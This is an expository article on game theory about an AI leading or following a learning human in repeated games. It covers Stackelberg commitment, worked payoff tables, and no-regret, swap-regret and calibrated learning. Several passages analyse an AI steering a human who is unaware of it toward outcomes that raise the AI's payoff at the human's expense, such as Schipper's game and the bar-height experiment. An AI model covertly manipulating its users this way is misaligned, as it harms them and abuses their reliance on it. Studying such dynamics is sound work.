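# Leading versus following a learning human in repeated games

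## Repeated games, a learning human, and the two stances

In a repeated game, the same players play a game many times, so each can learn from what the other has done. When an AI system plays with a person who is learning, it can follow, by choosing actions that respond well to what the person has been doing, or lead, by choosing actions for their effect on what the person will learn to do.

Suppose an AI system and a technician share the labelling of samples in a laboratory. Every morning each labels a batch, either by date or by project, without first seeing the other's choice. People can find things only when both use the same scheme. Labelling by project suits the work better, but the lab has always labelled by date. An AI that follows will notice the technician's habit and label by date for as long as the technician does. An AI that leads will start labelling by project and accept some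 days of mismatched labels, expecting the technician to switch.

### The stage game

Game theorists write such a situation as a payoff table. Each row is an action the AI can take, each column is an action the technician can take, and each cell lists the AI's payoff first and the technician's second. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| | Technician: date | Technician: project |
|---|---|---|
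| **AI: date** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **AI: project** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two players repeat this one-round game, called the stage game, for T rounds. In the model from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019), payoffs add up over the rounds, and late rounds count as much as early ones. A player may also choose an action at random with set probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. The payoff from a mixed strategy is the average over the cells, weighted by each cell's probability.

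A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If the AI labels by project with probability p, project labels earn the technician 2p on average and date labels earn 1 − p, so the technician's best response changes from date to project when p rises above 1/3. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. The lab has three equilibria: both label by date, both label by project, or each picks project a third of the time and earns only 2/3 a day on average. The definition does not favour the best of the three. If the lab has settled on dates, two players who only best-respond to each other will stay there.

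Now suppose the AI leads. The lab has used dates for ten days, and the technician best-responds to the AI's average behaviour so far (one of several models of a learner). The AI switches to project labels on day 11. By the end of day 16 it has labelled by project on 6 of 16 days, which is more than a third, so the technician switches too on day 17. By then each has lost 6 points compared with staying with dates. Both earn these back by the end of day 22 and are better off from then on.

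The lab's problem is a coordination game, in which players do well by matching each other's choices, and here both players also prefer the same match. Suppose instead that the technician finds project labels tedious, so that matching on project gives the AI 2 and the technician 1, while matching on date gives the AI 1 and the technician 2. They still need to match, but they disagree about which label to use. The game is now also a general-sum game, in which the players' interests are neither identical nor exactly opposed. The technician switches only after project labels pass two thirds of the AI's record, so the AI has to keep using them for 21 days instead of 6. After switching, the technician gets 1 a day instead of the 2 they used to get. The AI's persistence helped the technician under the original payoffs but harms them under these, although the technician responds just as sensibly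 in both cases.

### The Stackelberg equilibrium

The usual yardstick for what leading can earn comes from a one-round game in which one player commits to a strategy, and the other sees the commitment and then replies. It bears the name of Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who described it in 1934 for firms competing on quantity. Write x for the leader's strategy, pure or mixed, b for the follower's action, and u_L and u_F for the two players' payoffs. The leader's problem is to

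maximise u_L(x, b) over x and b, subject to u_F(x, b) ≥ u_F(x, b′) for every action b′ open to the follower.

The condition requires b to be a best response to x. A pair (x, b) that solves the problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the leader's payoff there is the Stackelberg value, V. The AI-led outcome is the Stackelberg equilibrium when the AI commits first, and the human-led outcome is the equilibrium when the human does. When the AI and the technician disagree about labels, the AI-led outcome is project labels and the human-led outcome is date labels.

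Commitment can do more than pick between equilibria. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through this game, with the leader choosing the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the row player a higher payoff than Down whatever the column player does. Without commitment, the row player therefore chooses Up, the column player responds with Left, and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player does better with Right, and the row player, now the leader, gets 2. The leader can do better still by committing to play Up with probability 49 per cent and Down with probability 51 per cent. Right remains the best response, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probabilities approach 50 per cent, the leader's payoff approaches 2.5. The follower's payoff meanwhile falls from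 1 to about a half, so part of the leader's gain comes from the follower's loss.

A leader that commits optimally never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, provided the follower breaks ties in its favor. As Conitzer explains, the leader could always commit to its equilibrium strategy, and the other player's equilibrium actions would still be best responses. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved a version that also covers games where ties cause problems. A commitment that isn't optimal can do worse, since a leader that commits to Rock in rock-paper-scissors loses to Paper. According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), outside degenerate games an optimal commitment that is pure always forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's reply. Such a leader only selects among existing equilibria,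 as the AI does in the lab. If the leader's best outcome is not one of these equilibria, as in Conitzer's game, it has to commit to a mixed strategy.

### Why ties matter

At even odds in Conitzer's game, the follower earns 0.5 from either column. The leader gets 2.5 if the follower chooses Right and 0.5 if they choose Left. The definition above lets the leader pick b as well as x, which resolves the tie in the leader's favour. This is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, while the weak version resolves ties against the leader.

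The choice of convention rarely affects the value V. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that the leader's possible payoffs can fill an interval when there are ties, but that the interval shrinks to a single number in generic games (roughly, those without special coincidences in their payoffs). The leader can back away slightly from the tie, as the 49–51 lottery does, and lose almost nothing. The optimal strategy is less robust. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that for almost all payoff tables the optimal commitment is unique, and that it is either pure with a single best response or mixed and unstable, meaning that the follower has another equally good reply that gives the leader a strictly lower payoff.

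This is a practical worry for anyone leading a person, because a person who is still learning will often choose an action that is only nearly best. The leader therefore has to give up a little of V to make the reply it wants better by a clear margin. Deng and colleagues have the leader break the tie by mixing in a small share of another strategy, against which that reply is strictly better than the alternatives. This assumes that none of the follower's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no other action or mixture does at least as well against everything the leader might play.

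Even when the leader has a margin, the equilibrium payoffs are a benchmark that one or both players may not reach. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) constructs two games that differ only in one of the follower's payoffs, which is 0 in one game and a tiny positive number in the other. In one game's equilibrium, the leader earns 0.6 and the follower almost nothing; in the other's, the leader earns 0.5 and the follower 0.6. Players who learn from noisy payoffs cannot tell the two games apart in time. Whatever learning methods they use, in at least one of the games a player falls short of its Stackelberg payoff by a total that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

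### Leading and following over many rounds

In a repeated game, no player needs to commit to anything beforehand. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, distinguished the two stances by what a player assumes about the other. A follower maximises its own payoff as if its behaviour had no effect on the other player, whereas a leader takes the other player's response into account. The same AI could take either stance with the same payoff table.

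*Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) gives a clear example with two software agents that have identical interests. In each round, both receive the same payoff, which depends on the actions they choose. Agent A cannot communicate with its teammate, Agent B. In the simplest case, B plays the best response to A's previous action.

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
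|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **a1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **a2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The pair has been playing a0 and b0, which earns A 25 points a round. If A follows, it keeps playing a0, its best response to b0. If A leads, it can switch straight to a2, earning 0 in the first round and 40 in every later round, or it can play a1 first, earning 10, then 33, then 40 from the third round on. Compared with earning 40 in every round, switching straight to a2 gives up 40 points and going through a1 gives up 37. The best route therefore goes through a1, even though it takes one round longer to reach 40. An agent that considered only the current round would take neither route, because the first step of each earns less than 25.

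Leading in this sense does not require moving first. The AI and the technician label their samples at the same moment every morning. Some authors use "leader" for whoever acts first within a round. For Donahue and colleagues, a chatbot's user leads because the user writes a prompt and the chatbot answers it, while a recommender system leads its user because it offers a list from which the user picks. In the sense used here, a chatbot's user who keeps adjusting prompts to whatever has worked lately is following, even though the user goes first in every round.

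Leading also does not require an announcement. In the classical model, the follower sees the commitment and the leader cannot back out of it. Stating a plan is weaker, as Conitzer points out about his own example. A row player who says "Down" still earns 1 more by playing Up, so the column player has no reason to believe it. (In the original lab, a simple suggestion might well be enough, since the AI would have no motive to mislead.) Over many rounds, the leader's record can replace the announcement. Deng and colleagues prove that, over a long enough game, a player can earn an average arbitrarily close to V against anyone whose learning meets a fairly mild standard. The standard is roughly that the learner does about as well as their best single action would have done. The leader achieves this by playing the same mixture throughout, without telling the learner anything.

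Authority also doesn't determine who leads. A ride-sharing platform sets the fares and has far more data than any driver, but its pricing algorithm reacts within moments to the supply of cars. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) recounts how drivers have sometimes gone offline together, waited for the algorithm to raise prices, and then returned for the higher fares. The drivers chose their behaviour for its effect on the platform's next move, so they led and the platform followed.

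### Leading someone who does not know it

If a record can replace an announcement, the person need not know that the AI is leading, or even see what it does. They only have to learn from experience which of their own actions work best. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tested something close to this. Twenty people used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a display "as small as possible". The bar's height was the person's own cost, which depended on their action and on a machine's action that they never saw. The machine set its action by a rule that depended on the person's action. It tried two slightly different rules, compared its own costs, and moved toward the one that gave it the lower cost. After repeated adjustments, play had shifted to about the point where the machine's cost was lowest, which left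 the people with higher costs. Throughout, people's choices stayed close to the best available to them, given how the machine was reacting.

The task was simple, a single movement with a continuous display of its cost, and the group was small. None of the participants could see the machine's moves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who could see them would have resisted. It does show that this kind of steering can work on real people who are sensibly trying to do their best.

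Research on leading and following addresses two questions: which outcomes each stance can reach and who loses by them, and what the human must be like for the stance to reach them. A technician who labels by date no matter what cannot be led, so the AI does best to follow. A technician who realises that the AI is trying to move them to project labels, but who prefers date labels, might keep using date labels in the hope that the AI gives up first. A technician who does learn from the bad days may judge project labels by how well they would have done against the labels the AI actually used, or by how well they would have done once the AI had reacted to the change.

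## What leading and following pay in five small games

How much a player gains by leading, and whether the other player loses as a result, depends on the payoff table. Five games in which each player has two actions show the main possibilities. We assume throughout that the follower knows the leader's mixture and plays an exact best response to it. An AI that follows a leading human therefore gets its payoff from the human-led outcome. If neither player leads, the pair may settle into any Nash equilibrium of the stage game or never settle.

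### Three coordination games

Suppose that date and project labels suited the laboratory equally well, so that the AI and the technician each get 1 if their labels match and 0 if they don't. In this pure coordination game, if either commits to a label, the other does best to copy it, and both get 1. Leading and following give the same payoff, so neither side has a reason to fight over the roles. A leader still helps, because without one they could end up in the game's third equilibrium, where both choose labels at random, match half the time and average 1/2.

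The stag hunt adds a risk. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Human: stag | Human: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **AI: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the AI hunts stag with probability p, the human averages 4p by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare, so the human hunts stag once p is above 3/4. The AI then averages 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is highest at p = 1. Below 3/4 the human hunts hare, and the AI averages 3(1 − p), which is never more than 3. The AI should therefore commit to stag, and both earn 4. The game is symmetric, so the outcome is the same when the human leads.

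Two hunters who both chase hares are also in equilibrium, at 3 each, and a follower would keep hunting hares. Leading can raise both payoffs by 1, but only if the leader hunts stag often enough. An AI that hunts stag 80 per cent of the time earns 3.8, while one that does so 70 per cent of the time earns 0.9, much less than the 3 it would have earned by hunting hares.

Another difference from the lab is that only the AI loses points getting there, because the human gets 3 from hare whatever the AI does. In the lab, both sides lost points while their labels clashed. Suppose the human best-responds to the AI's average behaviour and the pair has hunted hare for ten rounds. The AI then has to hunt stag for 31 rounds before stag makes up more than 3/4 of its record. It gives up 93 points in that time and needs another 93 rounds of successful stag hunting to earn them back. The human gives up nothing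 and gains one point per round after switching to stag.

The lab in which the AI prefers project labels and the technician prefers date labels is a battle of the sexes. Each player gets its favourite by leading, so the payoffs are (2, 1) when the AI leads, with the AI's payoff first, and (1, 2) when the technician leads. Mixing doesn't help the leader. If the AI uses project labels with a frequency x high enough for the technician to go along, it earns 2x, so it does best by always using them.

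When the AI leads, the technician gets 1 a day less than in a lab that had settled on date labels. But the game has another equilibrium, in which each player picks its own favourite 2/3 of the time. They then match on only 4/9 of the days and average 2/3 a day each. Compared with that equilibrium, the technician gains 1/3 a day by giving in to the AI, although they would gain more if the AI gave in.

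### Two games with a dominant action

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| | Human: cooperate | Human: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **AI: defect** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

An AI that commits to cooperating earns 0, because the human still prefers 4 to 3. The human also defects against every mixture, so the AI can do no better than to defect as well, and both earn 2. The result is the same if the human leads. A leader gains by changing which reply is best for the follower, and here no fixed mixture changes it. (Tit for tat, which copies the human's last move, can change it, because it ties what the AI does next to what the human does now.)

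These payoffs come from *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, where they form one corner of a larger game, the Traveler's Dilemma. Each player names a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, except that the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each player does best by naming one less than the other, until both reach 2, which is the only Nash equilibrium. But the follower's best reply now depends on the leader's choice, so the leader can influence it. If the leader names 100, 99 and 97 with probability 1/3 each, the follower can do no better than 99, and both average 98⅓. Leading therefore gets both players close to the 100 they would each receive if both named 100, whereas it could not help them escape the dilemma when they had only two actions.

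In *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, Schipper (2021) uses the fifth game, which he calls u2, to show why a player might want to teach a learning opponent.

| | Human: a | Human: b |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: b** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **AI: c** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Row b earns the AI more than row c in both columns, so an AI that follows always plays row b. The human's best reply is column b, and each earns 13. This is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the human-led outcome, because the AI would play row b whatever the human committed to, and the human would earn 13 from column b but 12 from the other column.

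The AI would rather have the human in column a. If it commits to row c, column a pays the human 7 and column b pays 6, so the human chooses a and the outcome is (15, 7). Mixing is better still. Let q be the probability of row b. The human then earns

- 12q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + 5q from column a,
- 13q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 7q from column b.

Column a is at least as good for the human as long as q is no more than 1/2. In that range the AI earns 16q + 15(1 − q) = 15 + q, so it sets q at 1/2. The AI then averages 15.5 and the human 7 + 2.5 = 9.5. Compared with the equilibrium, the AI gains 2.5 and the human loses 3.5, so their combined payoff is 1 lower.

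If the AI plays row b exactly half the time, the human is indifferent between columns a and b, and the AI's payoff would drop to 11 if they chose column b. A careful AI therefore plays row b 49 per cent of the time. Column a then gives the human 9.45, against 9.43 for column b, and the AI still gets 15.49. The human should also prefer this mixture to the pure commitment, which left them with 7, because row c hurts them whichever column they choose and the mixture uses it only about half as often.

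### What the leader can count on

In all five games, the AI-led outcome pays the AI at least as much as any Nash equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that something close to this holds for every game with two players and finitely many actions, provided that the leader can commit to any mixture and the follower, who sees the mixture, always plays a best response. Write l and h for a player's lowest and highest Nash equilibrium payoffs when nobody leads. Write L and H for the lowest and highest payoffs the same player can get in equilibrium when it leads. Then

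l ≤ L and h ≤ H.

In generic games, L and H both equal V, so V is at least as high as the player's best Nash payoff. In games with awkward ties, the leader can be sure only of L, which may be lower than h. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* gives a small example in which the human earns 1 in every cell. The AI's better row gives it −1 or 2, depending on the human's column. One Nash equilibrium gives the AI 2, but L is only −1 because the AI cannot give the human a reason to prefer one column over the other.

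The bound on H also covers correlated equilibria. In these, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player its own action, and neither player can gain by disobeying. If the AI and the technician tossed a coin every morning to decide whose favourite label to use, each would average 1.5, less than the 2 that a leader gets. The bound does not cover coarse correlated equilibria, where each player only has to prefer obeying the mediator to choosing one fixed action in advance. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a mediator could tell both players to name 100 half the time and 98 the other half. Each would average 99, and neither could earn more by choosing a fixed number in advance. That average is above the leader's 98⅓, so V is not a ceiling on what two players can earn together.

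Even when the theorem applies, leading may gain nothing, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, so an AI that leads a whole team cannot rely on them.

The leader must also be able to commit to a mixed strategy, which chooses between actions at random. In matching pennies, the AI and the human each show one side of a coin. The AI wins 1 from the human if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability and average 0. If the AI commits to heads, the human will play tails every time and the AI will lose 1 a round. Committing to tails is no better, so an AI that can commit only to a pure strategy is better off not leading.

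The guarantee depends on the leader being able to commit to its own equilibrium strategy, which here is a 50–50 mixture that a pure commitment can't reproduce. If the AI can commit to the mixture, it averages 0 again, but it can't do better. If it showed heads 60 per cent of the time, the human would show tails and the AI would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Conitzer points out that the same limit applies in every zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The best commitment in such a game is the maximin strategy, the one with the highest worst-case payoff, and it gives the same payoff as the Nash equilibrium.

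Committing to a mixture also differs from picking a pure commitment at random, as Conitzer explains, because in the second case the follower sees the result before replying. This matters for an AI that plays the same person repeatedly. Suppose that in Schipper's game the AI produces its half-and-half mixture by playing row b in odd rounds and row c in even ones. A human who spots the pattern will answer b with b and c with a. The AI then averages (13 + 15)/2 = 14 instead of 15.5, and the human averages 10 instead of 9.5. The AI gets the full value of a mixture only if the human knows how often it plays each action but can't predict the next one.

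### When the follower gains and when the follower loses

The guarantee does not cover the human's payoff. The leader has to choose a mixture to which the human's action is a best response, but that response can still leave the human with a lower payoff than before.

In two-by-two games like Schipper's, where the AI mixes in an action it would never play in a single round, the AI's best mixture leaves the human indifferent between their two actions. The human's payoff is therefore what they would get by keeping to their old action, so they gain if the AI's extra action raises that action's payoff and lose if it lowers it. In Schipper's game, the human's old action, column b, gives them 13 against row b and only 6 against row c, so an equal mix of the two rows gives them 9.5 on average.

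Compare this with another game from *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, with the AI again choosing the row.

| | Human: left | Human: right |
|---|---|---|
| **AI: top** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **AI: bottom** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Bottom is always better for the AI, so it plays bottom, the human replies with right, and both earn 0. If the AI commits to half top and half bottom, the human is willing to play left, which gives the AI 2.5 and the human 0.5. Right gives the human 0 against bottom and 1 against top, so the mixture makes them better off even before they switch to left. In both this game and Schipper's, the AI loses at least one point whenever it plays its inferior action, which helps the human here but penalises them in Schipper's game. In a third game from the same paper, both players earn 3 in equilibrium, and leadership raises this to 9⅓ for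 the leader and 6⅓ for the follower.

In two-by-two games without certain payoff ties, at most one player can have an optimal commitment that differs from all its Nash strategies. The paper proves that this is possible only if one of that player's actions is strictly dominated, meaning that the other action always gives it a higher payoff. The other player can then do no better as leader than to play a Nash strategy. The human in Schipper's game therefore has no commitment comparable to the AI's half-and-half mixture.

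A human follower who best-responds averages at least the payoff they could guarantee against an AI that tried only to minimize it. In Schipper's game this minimum is 7, because column a never gives the human less. The AI's pure commitment to row c leaves the human with exactly 7.

A similar split appears between competing firms. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) proves that the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned if both firms had moved at once. The result applies to symmetric games with a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium, provided that a firm's payoff from its best reply either always rises or always falls as the rival's choice increases.

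Two examples with invented numbers show both cases. Suppose two firms with no costs choose quantities, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they move simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one leads, it commits to 6 and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9. Now suppose the firms choose prices instead, and each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they move simultaneously, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one leads, it commits to about 4.29 and earns about 32.1, while the follower charges about 4.07 and earns about 33.2. Each firm would therefore rather let the other set its price first. The games differ because extra output from the leader hurts the follower, while a higher price from the leader sends customers to the follower.

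### The five games compared

Players who have to learn may not reach these payoffs. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) describes cases in which a learner who is unsure of the opponent's payoffs and faces an opponent who plans ahead cannot reach its expected one-round Stackelberg value in any equilibrium of the repeated game.

In the table, the AI's payoff comes first in each pair.

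| Game | Nash equilibria | AI-led outcome | Human-led outcome | What the human gains or loses when the AI leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | (1, 1) on either label; (1/2, 1/2) mixed | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Nothing if the pair already matches; gains 1/2 if both were choosing at random |
| Stag hunt | (4, 4); (3, 3); (3, 3) mixed | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | Gains 1 if the pair was hunting hare |
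| Battle of the sexes | (2, 1); (1, 2); (2/3, 2/3) mixed | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | Loses 1 compared with their favourite equilibrium; gains 1/3 compared with the mixed one |
| Prisoner's dilemma | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | Nothing |
| Schipper's u2 | (13, 13) | (15.5, 9.5) | (13, 13) | Loses 3.5 |

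## What it means to say that a human learns

The payoffs in the five games assume a human who knows the AI's mixture and best-responds to it exactly. In a repeated game, a person usually has to learn from experience what the AI tends to do, and the theorems on leading and following model this learning in several ways. Some use a rule that determines the person's next action from what has happened so far. Others require only that the person's results meet a certain standard, whatever method the person uses.

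### Responding to the last round or to the whole record

The simplest rule is to best-respond to the AI's last move, as if the AI would repeat it. This requires remembering only one round. Agent B followed this rule in the teamwork game by Stone and colleagues.

Fictitious play requires a memory of all the other player's past moves. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, define it as treating the other player's average past behaviour as a belief about their next move and playing a best response to that belief. This amounts to adding up what each action would have earned against every move so far and picking the action with the highest total. The technician who switched labels once the AI's record passed a third was using fictitious play. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) attributes the rule to Brown and says it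 matches an algorithm known in computer science as follow the leader. The "leader" in that name is the action with the highest total, not a player who leads another.

The two rules can disagree for a long time. In the stag hunt, hare always pays the human 3, while stag pays 4 with the AI's help and 0 without it. Suppose the AI hunts hare for 40 rounds and then stag for 60. A person who responds to the last round (and starts with hare) hunts stag from round 42 on and has earned 359 points by the end of round 100. A fictitious player is still hunting hare then, because stag would have earned 60 × 4 = 240 points against the AI's moves so far, while hare would have earned 300. The AI has hunted stag in 60 per cent of rounds, so the player believes it will hunt stag next with a probability of 60 per cent, which is below the 75 per cent threshold. If the AI keeps hunting stag, the two totals are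 equal after round 160, and the fictitious player switches in round 162 at the latest.

### Mean-based learning

Few people keep exact totals or act on the smallest difference between them. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, defined a looser version called mean-based learning. Let σ(b) be the total that action b would have earned so far, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let T be the number of rounds in the whole game. A learner is γ-mean-based if the following always holds:

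if σ(b) < σ(b′) − γT for some other action b′, the learner plays b with probability at most γ.

A learner is mean-based if their γ shrinks to zero as T grows. In a stag hunt of 200 rounds, a person with γ = 0.05 has a threshold of 10 rescaled points, or 40 original points, beyond which they rarely choose the action that is behind. If the other player has hunted hare for 40 rounds and then stag for 60, stag is 60 points behind, so this person hunts stag with probability at most 5 per cent in the next round. If the other player keeps hunting stag, the gap narrows to 40 points after round 120, and the definition no longer restricts this person's choice.

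Fictitious play never chooses an action whose total past payoff is lower than another's, so it is mean-based. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses the condition in this broad sense, without also assuming that the learner does well.

Most mean-based rules in the literature involve chance. Under exponential weights (also called multiplicative weights or Hedge), the learner multiplies an action's weight by a fixed factor for every point the action would have earned, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) recommends a factor for a game of 100 rounds. With that factor, the hunter in the example still hunts stag with probability 23 per cent in round 100. If both phases lasted a hundred times as long, and the factor suited the longer game,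 the probability at the end would be less than 0.001 per cent.

### External regret

Regret measures how well a person has done, whatever rule they used. Write a_t and b_t for the actions of the AI and the human in round t, and u for the human's payoff. The human's external regret after T rounds is

max over b of Σ u(a_t, b) − Σ u(a_t, b_t),

where both sums run over all T rounds. The first sum is what the best single action would have earned against the moves the AI actually made. The second is what the human did earn. A person has no external regret, and counts as a no-regret learner, if the expected value of this difference grows more slowly than T whatever the AI does. Their regret per round then shrinks to zero.

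Someone who hunts hare for all 100 rounds of the example earns 300, the most that any single action could have earned. Their regret is zero, even though the AI has hunted stag for the last 60 rounds. (The person who responds to the previous round has a regret of −59.) So a no-regret learner can be slow to switch, but they must switch eventually if the AI keeps hunting stag. If they kept hunting hare, their total regret from round 160 onwards would be T − 160 after T rounds, and their average regret would approach one point per round instead of zero.

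The definition is demanding because it must hold "whatever the AI does". Suppose the AI alternates between stag and hare. A person who responds to the AI's previous move will hunt stag whenever the AI hunts hare, and hare whenever the AI hunts stag. They average 1.5, whereas always hunting hare would have averaged 3.

A fictitious player is harder to fool, but the AI can still do it by predicting the player's next action. The AI hunts hare whenever the player is about to hunt stag, and stag otherwise. Play settles into a four-round cycle. For three rounds the AI hunts stag while the player hunts hare, which raises stag above 75 per cent of the AI's past actions. The player then hunts stag, and the AI hunts hare. The player averages 2.25 over the cycle, but would have averaged 3 by playing either action in every round.

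An AI with the payoffs of the stag hunt has no reason to do any of this, since it would average only 1.5 against the first person and 0.75 against the second. But large regret can also arise when nobody is trying to cause it. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe two players who both use fictitious play in a battle of the sexes, where a match gives √2 to the player who prefers it and 1 to the other. If they fail to match in the first round, they never match, because they always switch actions in the same round. Both get 0 in every round, while the best single action would have averaged at least 0.58.

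Hartline proves that any rule that doesn't use randomness can do much worse than always playing one fixed action. An adversary who can predict the person's choice can set the payoff of that action to 0 and the payoff of every other action to 1, so the person earns nothing. The person chose at least one action in no more than half the rounds, and always playing that action would have earned an average of at least half a point per round.

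Choosing at random removes the weakness. With exponential weights, expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / T), where k is the number of actions, h is the highest payoff, and T is the number of rounds. In the stag hunt, this bound is 0.67 points after 100 rounds and 0.07 after 10,000. The human doesn't need to randomize against an AI that draws its move from the same mixture in every round, and Hartline notes that follow the leader is the optimal rule in that case.

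Some no-regret rules are simple enough for a person to follow roughly. One is to choose each action with probability proportional to how much one regrets not having played it all along. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) introduced a procedure of this kind in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* and emphasised that it involves no sophisticated updating, no prediction and no fully rational behaviour.

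### Swap regret

A human can have no external regret and still use one of their actions badly. Suppose the human can also go fishing, which pays 4 when the AI hunts hare and 0 when it hunts stag. Over 100 rounds, the AI hunts each animal 50 times, and the human happens to always hunt the same animal as the AI. The human earns 350, while repeating any single action would have earned at most 300. But fishing would have paid one point more in each of the 50 rounds when the human hunted hare.

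Swap regret picks up this loss. Let π be a rule that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one. The human's swap regret is

max over π of Σ [u(a_t, π(b_t)) − u(a_t, b_t)].

In the example, the best π replaces hare with fishing and keeps stag, so the swap regret is 50. In a book chapter on regret, Blum and Mansour give the example of an investor who thinks afterwards, "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". A no-swap-regret learner's expected swap regret grows more slowly than T whatever the AI does. Such a learner also has no external regret, because π may replace every action with the same one.

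Deng and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds if the human has only two actions. A rule for replacing stag and hare that changes anything must turn everything into hare, turn everything into stag, or exchange the two. Turning everything into hare changes only the rounds in which the human hunted stag, and turning everything into stag changes only the others. An exchange makes both changes, so its gain is the sum of their gains. For the person facing the alternating AI, the gains per round are 1.5 from always hunting hare, 0.5 from always hunting stag, and 2 from the exchange. If a learner's external regret per round shrinks to zero, neither of the first two gains can stay above zero in the long run, so their sum can't either. This applies to the human in all five two-action games.

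With more actions, the difference can be large. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that two players can both have no external regret while using only strictly dominated actions. This is possible because external regret compares a player's mixture of actions with a single action used throughout. Each dominated action may have a better substitute, but the substitute for one may do badly in the rounds where the player used another. A no-swap-regret learner must avoid dominated actions in almost every round, because replacing each with its own substitute would always have increased the learner's payoff.

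*From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) shows how to turn any no-external-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. In Hartline's account, the new algorithm runs a separate copy of the old one for each action and scales each copy's payoffs by the probability of playing its action. A person could do something similar by recording the days they hunted hare and checking how hunting stag or fishing would have gone on those days. Learning is slower with this method, since the bound on regret rises by a factor of √k.

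### Calibrated forecasts

A person can also learn by forecasting the AI's next move and best-responding to the forecast. The theorems then require the forecasts to be calibrated. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on 20 per cent of the days with that forecast. Perfect calibration means that E[y | p] = p, where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

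Suppose that in 50 rounds the human forecasts a 90 per cent chance that the AI will hunt stag, and therefore hunts stag in all of them. If the forecasts are calibrated, the AI hunts stag in 45 of those rounds and the human averages 3.6 points a round, which is better than the 3 from hunting hare. If the AI hunts stag in only 30 of them, the human averages 2.4 points and has a total swap regret of at least 30 points.

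Suppose forecasts of the AI's behaviour led a person to choose the same action in a group of rounds. If the forecasts are calibrated, their average over those rounds equals the AI's average behaviour. The action was therefore a best response to what the AI actually did on average, and replacing it with another action throughout those rounds would have gained the person nothing. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) uses a weaker form of calibration that requires only that these averages match within each such group, and shows that it also leaves the person with no swap regret.

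A person can avoid swap regret without being fully calibrated. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, report Foster and Vohra's observation that forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts them has swap regret, whatever that person's payoffs. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, give an approximate version, in which low swap regret for everyone who relies on the forecasts requires low calibration error. But a person in a stag hunt has only one set of payoffs. They can have no swap regret even if they routinely put the chance that the other player hunts stag at 99 per cent when it is 80, because they would hunt stag either way.

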